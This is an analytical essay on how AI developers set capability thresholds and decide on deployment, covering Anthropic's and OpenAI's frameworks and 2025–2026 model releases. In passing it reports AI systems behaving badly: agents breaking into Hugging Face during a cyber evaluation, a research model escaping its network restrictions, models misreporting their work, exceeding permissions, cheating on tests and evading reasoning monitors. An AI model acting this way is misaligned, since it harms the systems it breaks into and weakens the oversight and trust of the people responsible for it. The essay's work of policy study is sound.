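In June 2026, a critic of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5 argued that the thresholds bias evaluations towards a verdict of "not crossed". If a threshold describes a complete catastrophic ability, evaluators need evidence about every part of it to conclude that a model has crossed, but only one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. Some part will always be uncertain because nobody can ethically test the whole process of making and using a weapon, so the bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

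Suppose that a dangerous ability has five parts, and evaluators are 80% sure that a model has each one. If their doubts are independent, the probability that the model has all five is 33%. The evaluators can then accurately report that the model has "probably not crossed" the threshold, but 33% is far above the table's cutoffs for the filter and for vetted access. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "not crossed" as "no safeguards needed".

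Risk can also rise sharply before a model can help with every stage, because gains on separate stages multiply. If each of five required stages has a 10% chance of success, a model that raises three of them to 50% without helping with the other two raises the overall chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 800. Where there are two routes past an obstacle, which Anterola and colleagues call an OR-gate, a model that can't help with one route may still help with the other. An attacker may also already have the skill the model lacks, or know someone who does.

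The critic's description fits some thresholds better than others. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, a threshold that already concerns a single bottleneck, the scarcity of experts. But an expert's job has many parts, so evaluators can still find one that a model does badly and deny that the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic added protections against novel weapons despite its finding. The critic objected that it did so at its own discretion, since no rule required it to act before a model reached the threshold. The proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would be tied to a particular bottleneck and to data that a company can collect in practice, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help, or how much human correction the model's work needs. Separate levels could cover knowledge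 and practical execution. Passing a level would trigger specific safeguards, and the company would have to justify any decision not to apply them.

The critic did not claim the expertise to say where the levels should be, so one could object that the proposal replaces one arbitrary line with several. Anterola and colleagues find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and that outsiders already struggle to compare them. More levels would make comparison harder unless companies used the same ones. Each new level is also another chance for random error to push a harmless model over a line.

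Even so, several rough cutoffs can do less damage than one precise cutoff. Suppose the developer in the table had a single trigger for the whole package of safeguards, up to and including no release. The package costs 13.1 and averts the entire loss of 100, so the best trigger is at about 13%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then get no safeguards, and the expected loss would be 10. With separate cutoffs, it would get monitoring and a filter, and the expected cost would be 4.1. Doubling all the separate cutoffs by mistake would make no difference to this model, because the filter would then come in at 4%, which is still below 10%. The benefit comes from matching each level to a safeguard of suitable cost, so the objection would apply to a warning level that triggers no particular safeguard.

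People may also stop taking low triggers seriously. At a cutoff of 2%, a model that only just reaches it is harmless 49 times out of 50, so staff will see many false alarms. The tuberculosis studies suggest this worry is realistic. De Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of about 2–3% for one form of the disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than harm they allow. In a Rwandan study, accounting for cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but a similar study in South Asia found no such increase, so regret may explain only part of the gap.

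Clinicians act on low probabilities when the danger is pressing. In a South African study of patients with HIV, the threshold for treating possible tuberculosis was a 3.4% probability of disease for unstable hospital patients and about 80% for stable ones. AI developers don't see a comparable emergency. They see the angry users a filter has blocked but not the attacks it prevented, so they will face strong pressure to ignore or raise a low threshold.

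This is a good reason to attach low triggers only to measures undemanding enough that many false alarms would be tolerable, and to make those measures start automatically. As models improve, most will pass the lowest levels, and passing them will no longer provide any new warning. The safeguards attached to those levels may still be worth keeping as a minimum for every model, but the developer will then need a new warning level closer to the red line.

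## What decides deployment near or above a threshold?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra on different terms, although it rated all three Critical for cybersecurity. It built GPT-6 Astra for general use but at first reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. It offered GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted security customers. Two weeks later, it put GPT-6.2 Astra on open sale. Something other than the rating must have determined who could use each model.

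A model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. The developer still needs a decision rule to determine what those safeguards should be and whether it may release the model once they are in place.

### What a decision rule has to settle

Heron, the invented model, crossed its threshold with an exam score of 68 and an uplift ratio of 1.5×. Its developer still had several questions to answer before it could release the model:

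- Which safeguards should it use? The developer chose a filter and tighter security, but it could have sold Heron only to vetted laboratories instead.
- What would show that they work? Hired testers attacked the filter. The rule should say how long they get, how skilled they must be and how often they may succeed.
- How much residual risk is acceptable? Heron's developer had a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year. Most real developers have no such number.
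- Does the rule cover use inside the company? A model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Who decides, and can anyone overrule them?
- What happens if the safeguards are late? The developer could delay the release, stop training, or go ahead with fewer users.

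If a developer leaves these questions open until the test results arrive, it will answer them when the model is finished and a delay is most expensive.

Two OpenAI documents are relevant to deployment decisions near or above a threshold: the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements.

| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
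|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards? | Chosen for each release, with examples for High and none for Critical | Tailored to the model and the form of release |
| What shows that they work? | A report on their effectiveness, their limits and the residual risk | A written justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it may fail |
| How much residual risk? | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it | Within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin |
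| Does internal use count? | Throughout development at Critical, and for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | In some cases, where a model might get round oversight |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, advised by the same group and, where available, outside experts |
| What if safeguards are late? | No release at High, and no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | No release until further measures reduce the risk |

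### How much is "sufficiently"?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, using cutoffs chosen in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as testing by human experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. They also choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level it must reach. These levels are a second set of cutoffs, and they matter at least as much as the first. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or ask for better ones. The framework gives examples of suitable evidence, such as how much effort testers need to get past a filter and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but it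 doesn't give the levels.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, mainly criticizes the framework for not stating a level of assurance. It argues that without one the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because any developer could promise to sufficiently minimize any risk, whatever it planned to do about it.

The critic worried most about safeguards against the model itself. OpenAI's examples of evidence for these safeguards include good behaviour in tests and in earlier deployments. A model that took catastrophic actions only rarely could pass such tests and still take one after release. The critic also expected the company's leadership to do what it wanted whatever the advisers thought. The framework partly supports that view, since leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. Only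 the board can overrule leadership.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), had claimed that the new version set "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient. The claim has some merit. The old approach reran the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A protected model would usually refuse and so score low, even if a determined user could get round the refusals. OpenAI and the critic both considered that approach flawed, and assessing each safeguard separately is clearly better.

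Even with a better way to measure safeguards, a developer still has to decide how strong they must be before release. OpenAI could commit to a level of assurance without specifying the safeguards, since it could reasonably argue that nobody can list the right ones for models that don't exist yet. For instance, it could promise not to release a High model if skilled testers get complete help with a dangerous task within 1,000 hours.

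### The 2026 acceptance test

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it shows how one developer applies the code's test for accepting risk. OpenAI assigns a model to a risk tier, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. If this residual risk is above acceptable levels, the company doesn't release the model until it has added measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework uses this phrase from 2025 as the condition for release, still without giving a number.

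The newer test adds a written justification that covers the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. Outsiders could check such a condition if OpenAI published it. Heron's limit of 1 in 50,000 is a fifth of its unprotected risk of 1 in 10,000, so the case for releasing it holds only while the filter stops at least eight in ten attempts. If later testers got past the filter three times in ten, everyone would know that the justification no longer held.

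The two frameworks also define harm differently. The risks in the 2026 document include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Yet its upper two tiers for cyber and biological risk use almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a tolerable level of harm, such a large difference in the definition would probably have changed them. A model that can help kill 50 people may have much the same abilities as one that can help kill thousands, but OpenAI doesn't argue that.

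### When a competitor is less careful

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

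There is a reasonable argument for this. In the earlier example, a filter that cost 1 and averted half of a loss of 100 was worth applying once the probability of danger passed 2%. Suppose that four in five of the attackers it stops would now succeed by switching to a rival model without such a filter. The filter then averts only a tenth of the loss, so it is worth applying only once the probability passes 10%.

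The remaining standard, "more protective than the other developer", can be very low if the other developer has almost no safeguards, and a still more careless release could lower it again. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The critic of the 2025 text still liked the clause, because admitting weaker safeguards publicly is better than weakening them silently, but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer.

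In every ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one of several factors in judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has no duty to announce when it does this. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without the company invoking the clause.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

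In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons.

It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic had to apply the higher standard. According to Anthropic, its policy required that standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. On that wording, the lack of a finding was enough to require the standard. But Anthropic also described the step as proactive, and as something the policy allowed. The safeguards were the same either way. The difference would have mattered if they had not been ready, because a company can postpone a voluntary precaution and release the model without it.

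The ASL-3 safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need them but that one of the next few might. It then had time to build the filters and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems where the model is stored. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

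Anthropic aimed the safeguards narrowly at jailbreaks that work consistently and draw out long chains of help with a weapon, rather than at every isolated fact or every trick that works once. This was a decision about how much residual risk to accept, which the threshold's wording doesn't specify. A company with the same test results could have set a much stricter standard for its filters, or a looser one.

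Anthropic also planned to keep testing Opus 4, and it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next higher standard, so the evidence was good enough to place the model below the upper threshold but not to show whether it had reached the lower one.

### Claude Mythos 5: a finding of "no", and protections anyway

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but added protections against novel weapons anyway.

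Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 but applied protections anyway. If a developer will protect a model whatever its evaluators conclude in a close case, they are under less pressure to reach the convenient conclusion. But the protections were discretionary, so Anthropic could have weakened them a month later, under commercial pressure or because users complained, and its finding on CB-2 would still have been accurate. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required it to defend the protections as adequate.

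### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of strong test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical.

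Before Astra's classification, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of it as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

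Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt" work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. One defense is that Astra was not yet rated Critical, and the framework requires only additional safeguards for a model that is forecast to reach that level. Another is that the new security requirements were the missing specification. The framework doesn't define how detailed a specification has to be, so it is difficult to show whether OpenAI followed the rule.

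OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't. By 18 August it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, while still working out what a Critical model needs, it designated Astra as Critical under the old text.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its training in August, the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the threshold. The two-week pause in some training looks mainly like a response to the break-in, since OpenAI later described it as time spent hardening its systems after that incident. In direct response to the finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring on 7 August from training and evaluations that involved tools to everything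 Astra did with tools.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

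That is strong evidence, but it doesn't match the threshold's exact wording. One way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. The company evidently judged that a model able to exploit flaws in a browser and an operating system could do the same to other systems. OpenAI therefore accepted a finding that placed more requirements on it, which is the opposite of the bias towards "not crossed" that Anthropic's critic described.

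In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate Astra would have needed.

The figure covers only the model's own refusals, not the separate filters that also check the conversation. But as with xAI's refusal limit, someone who keeps trying can succeed even when the average failure rate is low, so the residual risk depends heavily on how fast the company detects repeated attempts, and the announcement gave no figure for detection speed.

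OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It built a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face, with very hard tasks and a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack the software supply chain without authorization in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The rankings conflict because the tests differ, so a developer that uses only one kind of test could easily be overconfident.

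OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only the small group of testers had access for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI expected its safeguards to raise more false alarms than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that they could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

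### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved for another reason

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

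The problem concerned the model's behavior rather than a capability threshold, and OpenAI's explanation did not depend on how well the model could hack or help make a weapon. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authorization. A model that gives up quickly rarely oversteps, so improving either one can worsen the other.

Capability still matters indirectly, because a tendency to exceed permission is much more dangerous in a model that can break into well-protected systems. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with High or Critical cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and alignment (behaving as its developers intend) can be one such safeguard. OpenAI may have reasoned this way about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reasons it gave were about scope and honesty with users.

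No threshold triggered OpenAI's largest stoppage that month either. On 20 September, a different research model got round the network restrictions in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The incident also shows how OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts can fail. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the top category, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but it won't help if people are slow to give the order.

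### The same rating, different access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It is a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported. It scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting a given flaw in a remote system, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

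Because GPT-6 Cyber is built for this work, OpenAI couldn't rely on the model refusing it. OpenAI relied much more on choosing the users, and at first limited access to selected customers in a programme for authorized security testing. The Preparedness Framework allows this, since it accepts trusted access as an alternative or addition to refusals. An attacker could still steal a trusted customer's login, so OpenAI also added protections against stolen credentials.

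On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, and both went on open sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that anyone could now buy abilities comparable to those OpenAI had just restricted to vetted teams. The underlying abilities are comparable, but the two products have different safeguards. How much an unvetted buyer can do with GPT-6.2 depends on whether its refusals and filters work.

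There was some reason to doubt that. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during development, after which the company adjusted what the models would refuse. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Both findings weaken the evidence for any judgement of "sufficiently".

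The models also resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work inaccurately. GPT-6.2 may well have reported its work more accurately than GPT-6.1, or its omissions may have been less serious. OpenAI has a minimum standard for honesty about completed work, but unless it publishes the level, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard applied to GPT-6.1.

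GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released at its High level for AI self-improvement. The framework's specific guidelines for that level call only for security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft. thezvi credits OpenAI for declaring the result openly and increasing monitoring, but doubts that the added measures would be enough when they mattered most.

### How much did the thresholds decide?

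The table sets each threshold finding beside what the developer's policy called for and what the developer did.

| Model | Threshold finding | What the policy called for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None; crossing not ruled out | ASL-3, on one reading | Release with ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2 | Nothing specific to novel weapons | Protections against them anyway |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Critical not ruled out | Additional safeguards during development | Some work paused, the rest monitored |
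| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Release, with advanced cyber use restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None given as a reason | Not stated | Release shelved |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Vetted customers only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Open sale with safeguards |

Thresholds clearly affected preparation. Anthropic built ASL-3 because it expected to need it, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra on the day it announced that Critical was possible. Both companies acted because a model might cross a threshold, well before they could have proved that it had. If they had waited for a firm finding, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with weaker protection, and Astra would have spent another three and a half weeks in development without the added monitoring.

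They had much less effect on whether a model reached customers. No finding in the table kept a model off the market by itself, and the one release that OpenAI shelved was stopped because of the model's behaviour. This is partly how the policies are meant to work, since crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards that make release acceptable. The real test of a policy therefore comes when a model's safeguards fall short while competitors are releasing models, and none of the threshold cases here clearly put a company in that position.

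These cases may also be unrepresentative. Most of the accounts come from the companies, which have good reason to publicise caution and little reason to describe close calls that ended in release. But if a threshold led a company to drop a model early in training, the public would probably never hear of it.

Astra's cyber rating, Critical, is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a successor twice as capable would get the same rating. Unless the rewritten framework adds a level, every later deployment decision for OpenAI's cyber models will depend on the safeguards and on how much access each group of users gets.

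Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, with no live internet access in frontier training. Once employees use the model for practical work, safety depends more on its alignment and the controls around it. This process covers internal use much better than OpenAI's 2025 text does, because a model needs a review before internal use whatever its rating. The process is less clear about who decides, because OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group sees every one.

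## Should thresholds be fixed in advance?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had been the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and 11 others had adopted similar ones by then. The change reopened the question of how firmly a developer should commit itself in advance.

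Some people want developers to commit in advance to numerical thresholds and to what they will do if a model crosses them, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result. Others want developers to publish full risk assessments and judge each case, because tests cannot conclusively show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A third group wants governments to set the thresholds, because companies bear only part of the harm.

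### The case for committing beforehand

By the time a developer has its test results, it has paid for the model, and competitors may be close behind. Nearly every test also has flaws. It may be saturated, have too few participants, or measure memory instead of skill. Each objection may be correct, but a developer under pressure will look hardest for the ones that favour release.

Suppose three independent tests each have an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model. A developer that commits in advance to relying on one test will miss the model 20% of the time. If it instead runs all three and relies on the most reassuring result, it will miss the model 49% of the time.

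Fixing in advance what must happen when a model crosses a threshold also helps, because staff know what they have to build before the next model arrives. Anthropic says its old policy drove the development of its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The filters needed help from many departments with other priorities. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite criticized the old policy, but he thinks the company would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something very like it.

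Few developers have fixed in advance both a numerical threshold and what they will do if a model crosses it. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. Meta specified a consequence for each of its three levels (release, do not release, stop development) but defined the levels in words rather than numbers. xAI had numerical thresholds but had not tied them to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

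Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, probably came closest. It specified evaluations in advance, a three-month interval between rounds of testing, and a sixfold safety buffer for growth in a model's effective computing power. After a year, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short:

- One round of tests finished three days late.
- It had replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others that it considered better.
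- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the prespecified evaluations from its Responsible Scaling Policy and instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

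This experience supports both sides of the argument. A fixed test can force a developer to choose between keeping its word and using a better test. But outsiders can only hold a company to a rule if it is specific enough for them to tell when it has been broken. If Anthropic had promised to test "regularly", nobody would have known that it was three days late.

### What Anthropic replaced in 2026

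By 2026, the old policy therefore no longer set fixed scores, though its consequences were still fixed. The rewritten policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Question | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | Pause, with an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
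| What security do the higher thresholds call for? | A stricter standard, never fully defined | Protection against state-level thieves, as a recommendation for the industry |
| What does the company publish? | System cards, and summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |
| When must outsiders review the risk assessment? | Input from outside experts | Full public review, but only for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model |

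Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could also loosen them if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and some people now trust its other commitments less.

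Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is when a firm commitment would hurt Anthropic most and perhaps be most valuable. A later revision says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not require it to pause.

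### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, and they support different conclusions. The first is that risk was hard to measure. Anthropic had expected to recognise when a model crossed a threshold, and to be able to tell governments and other companies then that the danger had arrived. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

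This is a good argument against relying on a single score, but a weaker one against fixing the consequences in advance, because a developer can also decide beforehand what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's old policy had such a default, and the company applied protections to Claude Opus 4 even though the evidence was unclear.

The same default would have been much harder to follow at the next level, because one company might not have been able to build the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Applying the default there could have meant stopping development for years on evidence that Anthropic considered inconclusive. The expected-cost rule gives this argument some support, since a more burdensome measure needs a higher probability of danger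 to justify it.

Anthropic's second reason is competition: if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument would apply even if a test proved that a model was dangerous. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models, and every developer can make the same argument about the others.

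### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

The policy's lead author also argues that the old rules made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure. His account deserves some weight because this is awkward for an Anthropic employee to admit.

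He also thinks that a goal motivates people only if they can achieve it. Staff worked hard towards the 2025 safeguards, but the next set seemed so distant that they could only try long shots or improve security gradually. He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to look like a false alarm, since the company could not yet show others that its models were dangerous. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe those circumstances well enough to commit to one now.

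If the pressure of severe consequences distorts a company's verdict, another remedy is to keep the consequences and have someone outside the company deliver the verdict. He wanted outside review, but worried that few organisations were both expert and independent of Anthropic, whose employees have many ties to the AI safety community.

Williams and Freund had a rather negative view of the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which is the option they prefer.

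Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a credible warning, but a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't cause the same reaction. Other companies may also weaken their promises without becoming more transparent. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above some level of capability.

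### What the new reports add

Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. It must state how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that oversees the company) must both approve the report.

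For a full review, Anthropic gives the report, with almost no redactions, to outside experts who must have no financial interest in the company, and asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. A review is compulsory when the model is highly capable and the redactions are significant, but Anthropic's own leaders and oversight bodies decide whether those conditions are met.

Anthropic has since strengthened these checks in one way and weakened them in another. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to share the complete report with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised instead to share it with at least 200 employees (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). There may be good security reasons for that change, but Anthropic had presented employees' access to the complete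 report as a check on excessive redaction, and fewer employees now have that access.

The early results are somewhat encouraging. In its autumn review, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk from automated AI research but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which makes the review more useful than one that approved everything.

The roadmap also shows that case-by-case judgement can include fixed targets. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its "bug bounty" programme, who earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. The goal was much more specific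 than most capability thresholds because it had a date and a comparison group, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

### Clarification or loosening?

Thresholds written in words can change too. On 26 May 2026, three months after the rewrite, Anthropic changed the text of CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| Element | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
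|---|---|---|
| User | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| What the model must do | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Replace the specialist, so that the team can do everything from design to deployment |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
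| Point of comparison | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

In the policy's change log, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold. Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces the passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

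Critics replied that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross. They are right about the ability required. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to make a weapon would give significant help without replacing anyone, so it could cross the old threshold but not the new one. But the new threshold requires less harm. A model that enabled a team without a specialist to make a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross it, while the old threshold required something far worse. Overall, the change probably loosens the threshold, because a model is likely to help experts a great deal before it can replace them.

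Anthropic's argument about past models cannot show that the threshold was not raised, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one, and the company's old arguments would still work. A better test would be to look for models, real or imagined, that would be classified differently under the two texts. If there are none, the change is a clarification. Otherwise, the company should identify them and explain why the new classification is better.

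The timing of the rewording also matters. Opus 4.8 was not a hard case, because Anthropic concluded that it did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. But Claude Mythos 5, a month later, was a close call under the new wording. For the next few models, Anthropic could have reported a verdict under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change had affected any result.

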